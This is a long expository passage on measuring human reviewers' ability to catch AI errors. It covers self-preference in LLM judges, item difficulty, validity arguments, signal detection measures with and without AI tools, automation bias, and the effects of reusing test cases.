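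Hiding authorship may still be worthwhile. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models assess sets of story requirements chosen from a shared pool, so the selections carried no trace of writing style. With authorship hidden, the models no longer favoured their own selections. When a label attributed a selection to the judge, the judge scored it higher, regardless of who had made it. But code and prose do carry a style, so removing the author's name may not be enough.

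Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, question how much of this is self-preference. A model that got a question wrong may be unable to tell which answer is better, and so choose its own wrong answer about as often as another model's. When they compared those two rates in older models, about half of the earlier findings of bias lost statistical significance. The problem remains for anyone building a reviewer test, because a judge that is unreliable on questions it can't answer itself will be unreliable on hard cases.

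Ansari and colleagues advise using judges from several model families together with other measures. That helps, but the models can still make the same mistake. It is safer to have AI search supposedly sound cases for faults that the experts missed. If it demonstrates a fault, people can check the demonstration without trusting the model's judgement.

### Trying the cases out

Before the real test, the company should try the draft cases on people who will not take it later, such as contractors or a partner company's reviewers. The simplest measure of a case's difficulty is the share of a specified group that judges it correctly. The choice of group matters because nearly every recruit may misjudge a case that half of experienced reviewers get right.

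Psychometricians, who study the measurement of abilities, often describe difficulty in a way that doesn't depend on the group. In a common model, the probability that a person gets a case right is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))),

where θ is the person's ability and *b* is the difficulty of the case on the same scale. When the two are equal, the person has a 50% chance. The *discrimination*, *a*, is how sharply the case separates people just above that level from people just below it.

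The formula shows why easy cases reveal so little. Suppose *a* is 1 and a reviewer's ability falls by half a unit. The reviewer's chance of being right falls from 50% to 38% on a hard case, but only from 98% to 97% on an easy one. The best cases for detecting a decline are therefore those that current reviewers get right about half the time, or slightly more often.

This simple model ignores the fact that reviewers sometimes flag a faulty change without seeing its fault. Reviewers who flag 10% of sound changes will flag about 10% of faulty ones even if they see nothing wrong with them. If only 10% of these reviewers flag a particular faulty change, its fault is effectively invisible to them, and the case can't be used to detect any further decline in their ability to spot faults.

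To estimate how well a case separates strong from weak reviewers, testers can correlate reviewers' success on that case with their scores on all the others. A clearly negative correlation means strong reviewers do worse on the case than weak ones, often because the reference answer is wrong. But with only 24 reviewers, these estimates are too imprecise for fine distinctions. If 12 of them get a case right, the true rate for similar reviewers could plausibly be from 31% to 69%. A measured correlation of 0.2 is compatible with true values from about −0.2 to 0.6.

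A company this small should use such statistics only to find badly flawed cases. It can learn more by pooling results with other companies, or by comparing groups that differ a lot. If 11 of 12 experienced reviewers catch a fault and only 4 of 12 recruits do, a gap that large would occur by chance only about one time in a hundred. Even then, the experienced reviewers may know the company's conventions rather than being better at finding faults. Whenever testers discard a case, they should replace it with another of the same type, or the test will end up with too many of the errors that are easiest to write good cases about.

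### From a test score to performance at work

Even with good cases, it takes several further steps to conclude that people who do well on the test would catch the error at work. The psychometrician Michael Kane treats validity as an argument made up of such steps, each needing its own evidence. *Assessing professional competence in optometry* explains that a test can be valid for one purpose and not for another, and that statistics are only part of the case for its validity.

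*Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016) sets out Kane's four inferences for medical educators. For the example company, the inferences would look roughly like this.

| Inference | What the company claims | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The recorded result reflects how well the reviewer judged the case | Well-supported reference answers, and a rule for reviewers who reject a faulty change for the wrong reason |
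| Generalisation | Reviewers would score about the same on other cases from the same blueprint | Enough cases of each type, and similar results from two halves of the test |
| Extrapolation | Reviewers who catch these errors in the test would catch them at work | Realistic material and time limits, and a link between test scores and errors caught in daily work |
| Implications | Acting on the scores does more good than harm | Signs that retraining helps those who receive it, and a check for side effects |

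Cook and Hatala advise listing the assumptions and testing the most doubtful ones first. For people who review AI output, the most doubtful is probably extrapolation, the assumption that test results predict performance at work. Faulty cases are far more common in the test than at work, and reviewers know they are being tested, so the test may overstate what they normally catch. The evidence to settle this is slow to gather because each reviewer rarely encounters an unflagged serious error at work.

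Evidence for generalisation is easier to collect, but no amount of it can make up for a gap in extrapolation. It can also mislead in a small team, because reliability (how consistently a test ranks people) tends to be lower when the people tested are similar. A good test could therefore look poor when given to 24 equally capable reviewers.

The last inference is easy to overlook. Cook and Hatala illustrate it with a blood test for prostate cancer. The test result is strongly associated with the disease, but doctors no longer widely recommend the test for screening because it leads to unnecessary biopsies and to treatment that often doesn't help. Similarly, if the company has no time to retrain anyone, its test may do little except worry its staff.

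*Redeveloping a workplace-based assessment program for physicians using Kane’s validity framework* describes how Ontario's medical regulator applied Kane's approach to its peer assessment of doctors. The regulator first defined the purpose as giving doctors feedback and identifying those who needed follow-up. The developers then gathered evidence that the feedback was useful and the follow-up decisions were sound. A company that only wants to know whether its team is declining needs less evidence about each individual than one that might remove someone from reviewing. *The interpretation-use argument* reports the criticism that Kane's approach is too flexible to be practical, but a company with a team of 24 can fit its argument on a page and test the weakest claim first.

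### A fixed series and a current one

AI keeps improving, so the errors that reviewers face will change. If the company always uses the same kinds of cases, it will eventually test people on mistakes the AI no longer makes. If it keeps updating the cases, it can't tell whether a lower score means weaker reviewers or harder errors. It needs both a fixed set of cases, to show whether its reviewers have changed, and a set drawn from the AI's current errors, to show whether they are still good enough.

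Suppose reviewers catch 80% of the faults in both the fixed and current series this year. If in two years they still catch 80% in the fixed series but only 65% in the current one, they have kept their skill but the AI's mistakes have become harder for them to spot. They need training in the new kinds of error, or better tools. If they catch 70% in the fixed series and 80% in the current one, they have lost an ability they don't need for catching the AI's current mistakes. That may be acceptable, unless the company switches to an AI that makes the old mistakes.

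The United States has long tested its schoolchildren this way through the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal programme that runs two separate assessments on samples of pupils. The long-term trend assessment has tested reading and mathematics at ages 9, 13 and 17 since the early 1970s, with largely unchanged content. Main NAEP tests pupils in grades 4, 8 and 12, and its content changes with ideas about what they should learn. Because the two assessments use different questions and scales, scores can be compared over time within each one but not directly between them.

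Even NAEP's long-term series could not stay completely fixed. In 2004, NAEP replaced outdated questions and compared the old and new versions. Seemingly minor details matter too. In 1986, reading scores fell implausibly after changes to the test booklets. The company should therefore keep the instructions, time limits and screen layout of its fixed series the same, as well as the cases. It also tests the same people every time, so they may remember the answers, a problem NAEP largely avoids.

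The company should regularly remove from the current series any type of error that the AI has stopped making, but keep it in the fixed series. Hong, Burnham and Bye report that Epoch AI similarly dropped a basic chart-making task from its evaluation once Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. Splitting the 200 cases between the two series makes the results of each less precise, so the company may do better to run the fixed series once a year with all 200 cases and use the other session for current errors.

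### When no available person can judge

As AI takes on harder work, there may be nobody available who can judge whether a result is right. Formal checks or later outcomes may still establish the answer, and the company can then test whether reviewers with their usual help judge such work better than chance. It can also simulate the situation by giving reviewers problems that they can't judge alone but specialists elsewhere can, and measuring whether AI assistance brings the reviewers' verdicts closer to the specialists'. Researchers call this sandwiching because the AI knows more than the reviewers but less than the specialists.

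Without a reference answer, testers can't measure whether reviewers catch a wrong answer, but they can still test other parts of the work. A reviewer who can't judge a research finding can still notice that 22% of the runs returned nothing. Testers can seed faults of that sort, such as a cited source that doesn't support the claim. They can also include cases they know are beyond the team and see whether reviewers refer them to someone else or approve them anyway. These tests show whether reviewers recognise the limits of their competence, but a good result doesn't mean they would catch a wrong answer.

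The company can also measure how much of its work no one is competent to judge. Each year it could draw a random sample of the AI's output and have its best experts try to determine whether each piece is acceptable. If the share they can't determine rises from 5% to 20% over two years, the company's people can oversee less of the work, even if their scores on both series haven't changed.

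## Scoring reviewers with and without AI assistance

Signal detection theory separately measures how well a reviewer spots faults and how willing the reviewer is to flag them. A count of correct verdicts mixes the two, so it can fall because the reviewer has become worse at spotting faults or more reluctant to flag anything. More practice at finding faults would help only with the first problem. Signal detection theory also lets the company compare the performance of the reviewer alone, the tool alone, and the two together.

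### Why simple scores mislead

Percent correct depends on the mix of cases as well as on the reviewer. In the example company's ordinary work, where 1 change in 50 contains a serious error, a reviewer who approves everything is right 98% of the time. On the test, which has 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, the same reviewer would get 50%. The mix can also change which reviewer scores higher. Someone who catches 80% of faulty changes and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones gets 85% on the test, while someone who catches 70% and wrongly flags 5% gets 82.5%. At work, the first would be right 89.8% of the time and the second 94.5%.

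The catch rate doesn't depend on the mix of flawed and sound work, but a reviewer can raise it by flagging more. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that subtracting the false-alarm rate from the catch rate still gives a score that depends on both a person's ability and their general tendency to say yes.

### Sensitivity and the response criterion

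*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed applying signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, to people who oversee AI. For code review, the theory assumes that each change looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer. Faulty changes look more suspicious on average, but some sound changes look worse than some faulty ones. The reviewer flags any change that looks more suspicious than a certain cut-off.

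A *hit* is a faulty change that the reviewer flags, and a *false alarm* is a sound change that the reviewer flags. *Sensitivity*, written d' ("d prime"), is the distance between the average faulty change and the average sound change on this scale of suspicion, in standard deviations:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1, and any spreadsheet can calculate it. A d' of 0 means that the reviewer cannot tell faulty work from sound work at all. The *response criterion*, c, is the distance from the point midway between the two averages to the reviewer's cut-off:

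c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)].

The reviewer leans towards approving changes when c is positive and towards flagging them when c is negative. The table gives one reviewer's result this year and two possible results for next year.

| | Hits | False alarms | Correct verdicts out of 200 | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This year | 80% | 10% | 170 | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Next year, if stricter about evidence | 70% | 5% | 165 | 2.17 | 0.56 |
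| Next year, if less skilled | 70% | 10% | 160 | 1.81 | 0.38 |

With 70% hits and 5% false alarms, the reviewer misses 30 faulty changes instead of 20, but d' has not fallen. The reviewer only requires more evidence before flagging a change. With 70% hits and 10% false alarms, the reviewer also misses 30 but raises as many false alarms as before, and d' drops to 1.81. That is a real loss of skill if the rates are accurate, but chance could easily produce a difference this large on a single test of 200 cases.

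The criterion also rises in the last row, even though the reviewer flags as many sound changes as before. It rises because c is measured from the midpoint between the distributions for faulty and sound work, and that midpoint moves when the two become harder to tell apart. The company should also check the false-alarm rate before concluding that a reviewer has become more reluctant to flag changes.

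A change in criterion is common. Stanislaw and Todorov report that quality-control inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as their shift goes on, usually because their criterion has changed. If this happens to a reviewer, the company might explain how much worse a missed fault is than a false alarm. It could also ask reviewers to flag anything slightly doubtful, then re-examine only the flagged changes by a stricter standard. Radiologists adopted a similar two-stage method after learning that different criteria partly explained why they disagreed about the same X-rays.

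The company should calculate d' for each reviewer and average the results. If one reviewer has 70% hits and 5% false alarms, and another has 90% and 20%, both have a d' above 2.1. Their combined rates, 80% and 12.5%, give only 1.99.

d' also cannot be calculated directly for a reviewer who raises no false alarms, because z(0) is infinite. A common solution is to add 0.5 to the numbers of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the numbers of flawed and sound cases. Hautus (1995) compared this correction with another and found it less biased. But it cannot make up for a lack of data. With 100 sound cases, raising one false alarm instead of none still lowers d' by 0.4. If most reviewers raise no false alarms, the test needs more sound cases, or ones that are easier to mistake for flawed cases.

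### Checking the equal-variance assumption

These formulas assume that reviewers' impressions of sound and faulty changes each follow a bell curve, with equal variance. Equal variance is doubtful in code review, where sound changes may look much alike while faults range from obvious to almost invisible. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that simple verdicts of "faulty" or "sound" cannot test the equal-variance assumption, but ratings can.

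If reviewers rate each case as surely faulty, probably faulty, probably sound or surely sound, the testers can calculate d' at three cut-offs. If only "surely faulty" counts as a flag, one reviewer might have 59% hits and 2% false alarms, for a d' of 2.28. Adding "probably faulty" raises these to 80% and 10%, for a d' of 2.12. Adding "probably sound" raises them to 93% and 30%, for a d' of 2.00.

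With equal variance, the three values would be the same apart from chance. Plotting z(hit rate) against z(false-alarm rate) is another check, since equal variance should give a straight line with a slope of 1. Here the slope is about 0.8, so impressions of faulty changes vary about 1.25 times as much as impressions of sound ones. This reviewer could appear to improve from one year to the next just by becoming stricter.

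If the slope clearly differs from 1, Gan and Gan recommend replacing d' with an index that allows for unequal variances. An alternative is the area under the curve of hit rate against false-alarm rate, which runs from 0.5 for chance performance to 1 for perfect performance. One reviewer's 200 ratings give only a rough estimate of the slope, so the company should average the slopes of all 24 reviewers.

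### What the tool adds

Each reviewer should take both the aided and the unaided test, because comparing one group's aided results with another group's unaided results would mix the tool's effect with differences between the people. So that nobody sees a case twice, the company can divide its cases into two matched sets. Half of the reviewers do set A alone and set B with the tool, and the others do the reverse. The order of the two tests should also vary, so that tiredness doesn't affect one more than the other.

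Gan and Gan use the two results to separate the tool's contribution from the reviewer's. Suppose that the reviewer and the tool each produce an estimate of how likely a change is to be faulty, and that their random errors are unrelated. A well-weighted average of the two estimates is more precise than either, for the same reason that several measurements are better than one. Statisticians define precision as one divided by the variance, and the precision of independent sources adds up. Since d'² is proportional to precision, it adds up too:

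d'² with the tool = d'² without the tool + d'² of the tool alone.

Gan and Gan illustrate this with a simulated organisation whose false-alarm rate is always 5%. Its staff catch 50.0% of errors without their automated checker and 91.1% with it, which gives d' values of 1.645 and 2.993. Squaring these gives 2.71 and 8.96, so the checker contributes the difference, 6.25. Of the 2.71 that staff achieve alone, 0.25 is what they could achieve without training in the task, and the other 2.46 comes from their expertise.

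The same arithmetic shows how much an aided test can understate a reviewer's loss of skill. Suppose the example company's tool flags 90% of faulty changes and 10% of sound ones, which gives it a d' of 2.56. The reviewer whose unaided d' is 2.12 could at best reach 3.33 with the tool. If the reviewer's unaided d' falls to 1.81, the best aided result falls to 3.14. The unaided loss is 0.32, but the loss in the best aided result is only 0.19.

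### When the parts do not add up

To find out what the tool could contribute, the company should score the tool alone on the same cases. Suppose the reviewer with an unaided d' of 2.12 uses the tool and catches 90% of faulty changes, while raising false alarms on 5% of sound ones. The aided d' is then 2.93. The tool has added 4.06 to the reviewer's d'², although its own d'² is 6.57.

Part of the shortfall arises because the tool outputs only "flagged" or "not flagged", so the reviewer can't see how strong its evidence was. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to a study of diagnostic aids, gives an approximate correction by Meyer and Kuchar. It subtracts 0.3 times the product of the two d' values from the sum of their squares, assuming the aid's cut-off is the best one for its users. For this reviewer, the correction accounts for 1.63 of the missing 2.51, leaving 0.88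 unexplained, and lowers the best possible aided d' from 3.33 to 3.07.

The tool and the reviewer may tend to miss the same faults, perhaps because both rely on the same mistaken documentation. Testers can check for this overlap by seeing whether reviewers working alone do unusually badly on the faults that the tool misses. Reviewers may also defer to the tool when their own judgement was better, or give it too little weight.

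People commonly seem to give an aid too little weight in laboratory tasks. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) asked people to judge, with and without an aid, whether images of blue and orange dots were mostly blue or mostly orange. The aid was right 93% of the time and had a d' of 3. Across three experiments, it raised people's d' by only about half a point, leaving it about one point below the sum-of-squares prediction. On average, people would have done better by relying entirely on whichever was more accurate, themselves or the aid. Overlap between their errors and the aid's cannot explain this, because the experimenters generated the aid's errors at random. Showing people how strong the aid's evidence was didn't help.

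A better aid can make the shortfall larger. *Leaving money on the table* (2025), a study of 127 people, found that performance fell furthest below the best possible level when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (2020) reports the same effect of reliability. The shortfall could therefore grow after the example company upgrades its tool, even if its reviewers haven't changed.

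Scoring the tool alone can also reveal help that people are failing to use. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 50 physicians, summarised in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Comparing only the two groups of physicians would have suggested that the model could not help much.

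Sometimes a reviewer and a tool do better together than the formula predicts. For example, a vague warning may be useless to a novice but direct an expert to the right line of code. Gan and Gan suggest checking whether the tool adds more to d'² for people whose unaided d' is higher. If it does, the reviewer's skill and the tool reinforce each other, and the formula's simple sum no longer applies.

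The formula also applies to one type of error at a time, on which both the reviewer and the tool have some evidence. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compared human and AI reviews of instruction files for AI agents. AI reviewers commented mostly on issues like formatting and broken references, while people more often noticed what was missing or untrue. When researchers asked three dedicated AI reviewers to examine the same changes, each raised less than 4% of 1,912 concerns that people had raised. Because the overlap is so small, a single d' for all errors would hide what each side contributes. The company should calculate d' separately for each error type in its blueprint, pooling reviewers when one person has too few cases.

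### Measuring automation bias

Even people who underuse a good tool may follow it when it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms of this automation bias: overlooking problems that a system fails to flag and acting on its incorrect advice. The size of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, so a company cannot simply use an estimate from another field.

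Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The suggestions were right for the first ten images, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

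These gaps overstate the harm, because correct suggestions probably also helped the radiologists. Measuring the harm alone requires knowing how they would have rated the same images without any suggestion. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports on a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice reduced accuracy significantly below baseline.

The example company can build such a baseline into its test. It collects faulty changes that its tool actually missed, and gives each one to half of the reviewers with the tool's all-clear and to the other half without the tool. If reviewers catch 60% of these faults without the tool but only 35% after an all-clear, the all-clear lowers the detection rate by 25 percentage points. The company can run the same comparison on sound changes that the tool wrongly flagged, to measure how often a flag leads reviewers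 to reject good work. With ten missed faults and 24 reviewers, the company gets 120 verdicts in each condition, which is enough to show a large effect across the team on those ten faults but not to assess any one person.

If the tool is wrong far more often in the test than at work, reviewers may notice and stop trusting it. The company should therefore spread the cases where the tool is wrong over several sessions, and leave out any extra ones when calculating how well reviewers ordinarily perform with the tool.

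*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists working with AI, describes a more direct measure. A person judges a case alone, then sees the AI's advice and can revise the verdict. The measure is how often wrong advice overturns a correct first judgement. The first verdict shows what the person thought before seeing the advice, but people who have committed to a verdict may be harder to sway than reviewers who see the tool's output first, as reviewers at this company do.

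Deference doesn't always reduce accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 members of the public whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, while others saw an AI's recommendation that was right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor d' differed significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say that the theme was there. Their criterion was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than that of people working alone, depending on what else they saw. Participants who could explore the evidence with the AI but saw no recommendation had about the same criterion as those working alone.

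People who knew more about such puzzles had a higher d' but not a different criterion, from which Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible. Their data don't establish this, since the participants were not professionals. But the experiment shows why the company should compare c as well as d' between the aided and unaided tests. An average c could hide the effect if flags lower it and all-clears raise it, so the company should also calculate c separately after each. Bartlett and McCarley did this and found that c was about 1.3 lower when the aid's answer was yes than when it was no. Some of that shift is sensible, because reliable advice should influence a verdict.

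Testers should also record how each reviewer used the tool, because test results cannot show this. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed people checking an AI agent's code and examined 71 instances of tasks with hidden defects. In 23 of them, participants made only general checks, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to "check" its solution without saying what to look for. A reviewer who asks a tool to check itself this way has little independent evidence for disagreeing with it.

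### How changing the permitted tools changes a test

Evidence from medical certification suggests that one set of cases may not work for testing reviewers both with and without AI, because the tool may not make every case easier. The American Board of Family Medicine lets doctors it has certified choose between a one-day exam and a series of online questions spread over three or four years. In the exam, doctors have about 1.3 minutes per question and cannot look anything up. Online, they have five minutes per question and can use books, journals and the internet, but cannot ask other people.

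O'Neill, Stelter and Wang (2024), in *Examining the Construct Stability of the Family Medicine Certification Scale*, compared how difficult 298 questions were under the two sets of rules. The online results came from 11,497 doctors, and the exam results came from whoever took the exam when each question last appeared. If more time and outside sources made every question easier by about the same amount, the questions would keep roughly the same order of difficulty.

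Of the questions, 128 (43%) became easier, 60 (20%) became harder, and 110 (37%) showed no significant change. The correlation between the two sets of difficulties was 0.56, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The 37% is probably an overestimate, because many questions had appeared only in trials with few doctors, which made changes hard to detect. Among the 106 questions that had counted towards exam scores, which had much more data, only 20% showed no significant change.

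Two of the board's physicians looked into why some questions had become easier and others harder. Almost all the questions that had become easier contained keywords that led to an answer, or at least narrowed the options, within two or three minutes of searching. Those that had become harder were mostly complex cases that required more reading and several searches, which were difficult to finish in five minutes.

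That explains why searching might not help, but it explains less well why a question would become harder with searching than without it. Doctors may have wasted time on fruitless searches. The method could also be partly responsible, because it measures each question's difficulty relative to the others. When most questions become easier, one that stays the same can look harder. The doctors who answered online had also volunteered for that format, and may have differed from those who took the exam.

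When a question's difficulty has changed, the board treats it as a new question and re-estimates its difficulty, so that the same passing standard applies to both formats. The example company has too few reviewers to do this reliably, so it should keep separate records for its aided and unaided tests and never fill a gap in one with a result from the other.

The study also shows why the company must define "unaided" precisely. Reviewers might lose the AI tool but keep the documentation, the ordinary automated tests and the ability to run the code, since they would still have these in an outage. Internet search needs its own rule because many search engines now give AI-written answers. If the company allows search one year and forbids it the next, a change in d' may reflect the rule rather than the reviewers. A new version of the AI tool also changes the aided test, so the company should record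 the version and, if possible, run the old and new versions side by side once.

### Which result matters

O'Neill and colleagues considered which exam rules are better for deciding whether a doctor should pass. Allowing searches is closer to how doctors work, while an exam from memory identifies doctors with serious gaps in their knowledge. The same considerations apply to reviewers, but for them the choice depends mainly on what could go wrong with the AI.

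If the tool can go offline while the work has to continue, the unaided result matters most, and the test cases should resemble the work reviewers would face in an outage. If the tool is always available and its errors are well understood, the aided result matters more. If the tool can mislead reviewers, both tests are needed, along with a comparison of their results on cases where the tool is wrong. Reviewers might easily find a fault when working alone but still approve the work after the tool reports no problem, so a good unaided result doesn't guarantee that they would resist bad advice.

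The results with and without AI assistance are most useful together, as the patterns below show. These patterns apply when the cases and permitted tools are comparable from year to year and the changes are too large to be due to chance.

| Reviewer alone | Tool alone | Reviewer with tool | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Improves | Steady or improves | A better tool is hiding a loss of skill |
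| Steady | Falls | Falls | The tool has become less informative, perhaps because the work has moved beyond what it covers |
| Steady | Steady | Falls | Reviewers are using the tool less well, by deferring to it or ignoring it |
| Falls | Steady | Steady | Reviewers are losing skill but making better use of the tool, or following it more closely |

The company has to score the tool on new cases from current work, as Gan and Gan recommend, to notice a decline. A tool can get worse without an outage, and the old cases would not reveal it.

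### Response time and confidence

Neither d' nor c reflects how long a reviewer took. A reviewer whose d' stays at 2.12 but who now needs 35 minutes per change instead of 20 has lost some of the ability the company relies on. The company should set the same time limit at every session, record the time for each case, and count a fault as caught only if the reviewer flags it before the limit. It should also report times separately for correct and incorrect verdicts, since a reviewer may have become faster through skill or by skimming.

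Faster work with AI can be an improvement. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people checking whether debt claims met legal requirements. With an AI assistant, they made about half as many errors on some requirements and generally worked 24% to 34% faster. But in Benk and Miller's experiment, people given a simple recommendation took 28.9 seconds per decision, while those who explored the evidence without one took 48.5 seconds. Their accuracy did not differ significantly. A shorter time shows that the tool saves effort, but the company needs to examine cases where the tool is wrong to find out whether people are also checking less.

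Confidence matters because reviewers who know they are unsure can ask for help. After each verdict, the company can ask the reviewer how likely the verdict is to be right. If a reviewer says "90% sure" on 60 cases and is right on 45 of them (75%), the reviewer is overconfident by 15 percentage points. The company should compare confidence with accuracy in both tests, and look closely at faults that reviewers approved with high confidence. If accuracy falls over the years while confidence stays the same, reviewers will refer too few changes to a colleague and will confidently approve faulty ones.

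## What happens when test cases are used again

Hard cases with verified answers are expensive, so a company will want to reuse them. But people tend to score higher when they retake a test, and the rise can hide a decline in skill. How much this matters depends on why the scores rose.

### Memory, familiarity and learning

*Different Perspectives on Retest Effects in the Context of Spatial Thinking* lists the usual explanations for higher scores on a retest. People may have improved at what the test measures, learned tricks that work only on that test, or grown used to its materials. For a test of reviewers, it is more useful to distinguish between memory of a particular case, familiarity with the test, and real learning.

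If a test reuses a faulty billing change from last year's test, a reviewer who remembers the fault can flag the change without reading it. Flagging it is then no evidence of skill, whatever the company uses the test for.

Familiarity with the test format is a smaller problem. Reviewers learn how the test screen works, how long to spend on each case, and that about half the cases are faulty. This distorts a comparison between a first test and a second, but the effect wears off. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, a review of research on computer-written test questions, reports that gains from retesting level off after several sittings. Familiarity can also make results more accurate. Tang and Schultz (2020), in *The Effect of Repeat Exposure to Simulation Based Items*, describe research in which repeat candidates' second exam scores were a more valid measure of their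 ability than their first. The company can prevent most of the distortion by giving everyone, including new recruits, a practice session before the first test that counts.

Real learning is harder to deal with because it changes the reviewers. In another article from the series *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, Fraundorf, Caddick and colleagues (2023) report two meta-analyses in which people remembered material better after being tested on it than after restudying it, by 0.50 and 0.70 standard deviations. Some studies still found a benefit 8 to 24 months later. Testing reviewers twice a year may therefore slow the decline the company is trying to measure. The scores would be correct for the tested reviewers, but they would not show how working with AI affects people who take no test, or skills the test leaves out. If reviewers would otherwise lose six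 percentage points a year and the test restores four, the company sees a fall of two, while its untested contractors lose six.

*The Effect of Spaced Repetition on Learning and Knowledge Transfer* (2025) reports a randomised trial of 26,258 family doctors and trainees that partly separates learning from memory of specific questions. Some participants saw six earlier questions again once or twice, while a control group did not. The researchers gave priority to questions that people had got wrong while feeling sure of their answer. At the end of the repetition period, the repetition group answered 58% correctly and the control group 43%. About a year later, on rewritten versions of the questions, the scores were 58% and 52%. The repetition group's learning carried over to new wording, but scores on the original questions probably overstated how much they had learned. Ordinary forgetting over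 the extra year may also explain part of the smaller gap.

### What licensing exams show

People who fail a licensing exam often retake it, so exam boards have plenty of data on repeated questions. Raymond, Neustel and Anderson (2007) compared candidates who retook an identical exam with candidates who received a parallel one with different questions. Tang and Schultz report that both groups improved, with no measurable difference between their gains. Feinberg, Raymond and Haist found the same in *Repeat Testing Effects on Credentialing Exams* (2015). In *Reinstatement Candidate Credentialing Exam Performance* (2022), Babcock and Siegel report that the share of repeated questions those candidates answered correctly rose by 4.7 percentage points. They themselves found a rise of 5.6 points among 4,737 repeat candidates for a medical imaging certificate.

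Part of any such gain is luck, because people who fail an exam have, on average, scored slightly below their ability and would tend to do better next time even if they had learned nothing. This affects identical and parallel exams alike, so it does not bias the comparison between them.

*The Impact of Repeated Exposure to Items* (2015) measured more precisely how much candidates benefit from having seen a question before. In the study, 988 candidates took a family medicine exam twice in one year, in two versions that shared 99 questions. Their overall ability rose by 0.187 logits, enough to raise a 50% chance of answering a question correctly to 54.7%. On the second attempt, they did better on the questions they had seen than on the new ones, but only by 0.029 logits, which is less than one percentage point. This is an average, so a few candidates could still have memorised questions, looked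 up the answers and gained much more.

Most of this research concerns multiple-choice questions. Reviewing a software change is more like the simulated work tasks that Tang and Schultz studied, which can take 20 minutes each. They examined 16,133 people who had failed a licensing exam and saw at least one of the same tasks again when they retook it. For those who returned in the next quarterly testing window, estimated ability rose by 0.25 on reused tasks and 0.20 on new ones. For those who returned three windows later, it rose by 0.48 and 0.39. In both groups, the gain was about a quarter larger on reused tasks. Tang and Schultz doubt that memory explains this difference, because the benefit of remembering a task should fade with time.

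Other studies have found a clearer advantage from repeating the same test. Zhou and Cao (2020), in *Does Retest Effect Impact Test Performance of Repeaters in Different Subgroups?*, report that candidates who took the same version of a licensing test twice tended to gain more than those who took different versions. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* gives average gains on cognitive ability tests of 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations for identical tests and 0.22 to 0.23 for alternate ones. Nearly half of the gain on identical tests therefore seems to come from seeing the same questions again.

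### Why colleagues may gain more than exam candidates

The candidates in most of these licensing studies had failed, and exam boards seldom tell people which questions they got wrong, so these candidates had little worth remembering. Feinberg and colleagues found that when people missed the same question twice, they picked the same wrong option 68% of the time. Random guessing among three wrong options would give 33%. But reviewers who caught a fault the first time have a correct verdict to remember, and so do those who later found out what they had missed.

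Exam candidates are also mostly strangers, whereas 24 people who work together may well discuss an interesting fault. Someone who missed the first session may therefore know the answer by the next one. None of the comparisons of identical and parallel exams measures the effect of such discussion. The nearest evidence Tang and Schultz cite is a study of classroom tests, where people do know one another. The study concluded that using a question several times within a short period may harm the exam's quality.

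Long gaps between uses reduce the problem. Babcock and Siegel studied 683 people who had once passed the imaging exam, later lost or gave up their certificate, and retook the exam after a median of 9.8 years. On questions that appeared both times, 17.2% of answers went from right to wrong and 9.3% from wrong to right. Having seen the questions before did not hide the decline. But few companies could leave a case unused for ten years, and these candidates had not spent those years in an office with others who had taken the same test.

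### How many cases a company needs

The simplest protection is rotation, which means using a set of cases once and then resting it until people have forgotten it. The example company uses 200 cases per test and tests twice a year. If no case may return for three years, it needs

200 × 2 × 3 = 1,200 cases.

If the company uses one of its two yearly sessions for the fixed series and the other for the AI's current errors, each series accounts for 600 of them. The fixed series then consists of three sets that follow the same blueprint and are used in rotation. A separate aided test of the same length would double the total.

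If a case takes half a day to write and verify, producing 400 cases a year for a team of 24 will keep one person busy almost full time. The workload falls after three years, when the company can start reusing the fixed sets. The company could also halve the number of cases per test, which would make the results less precise, or rest cases for only two years, which would cut the pool to 800. The three-year rest period is a guess, because nobody seems to have measured how long reviewers remember cases they have judged. In cognitive tests, retest gains are largest after short intervals but remain noticeable after several years.

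### Caps on exposure

A case's *exposure* is how often, and to how many people, testers have shown it. Exposure matters to large testing programmes because many use adaptive tests, in which software picks each question based on the person's answers so far. This is efficient, but the software keeps choosing the most informative questions and rarely uses some others, as *Overexposure and underexposure of items in computerized adaptive testing* (2001) explains. According to *S2A3* (2026), a common standard for high-stakes exams is that no question should reach more than about 20% of test-takers.

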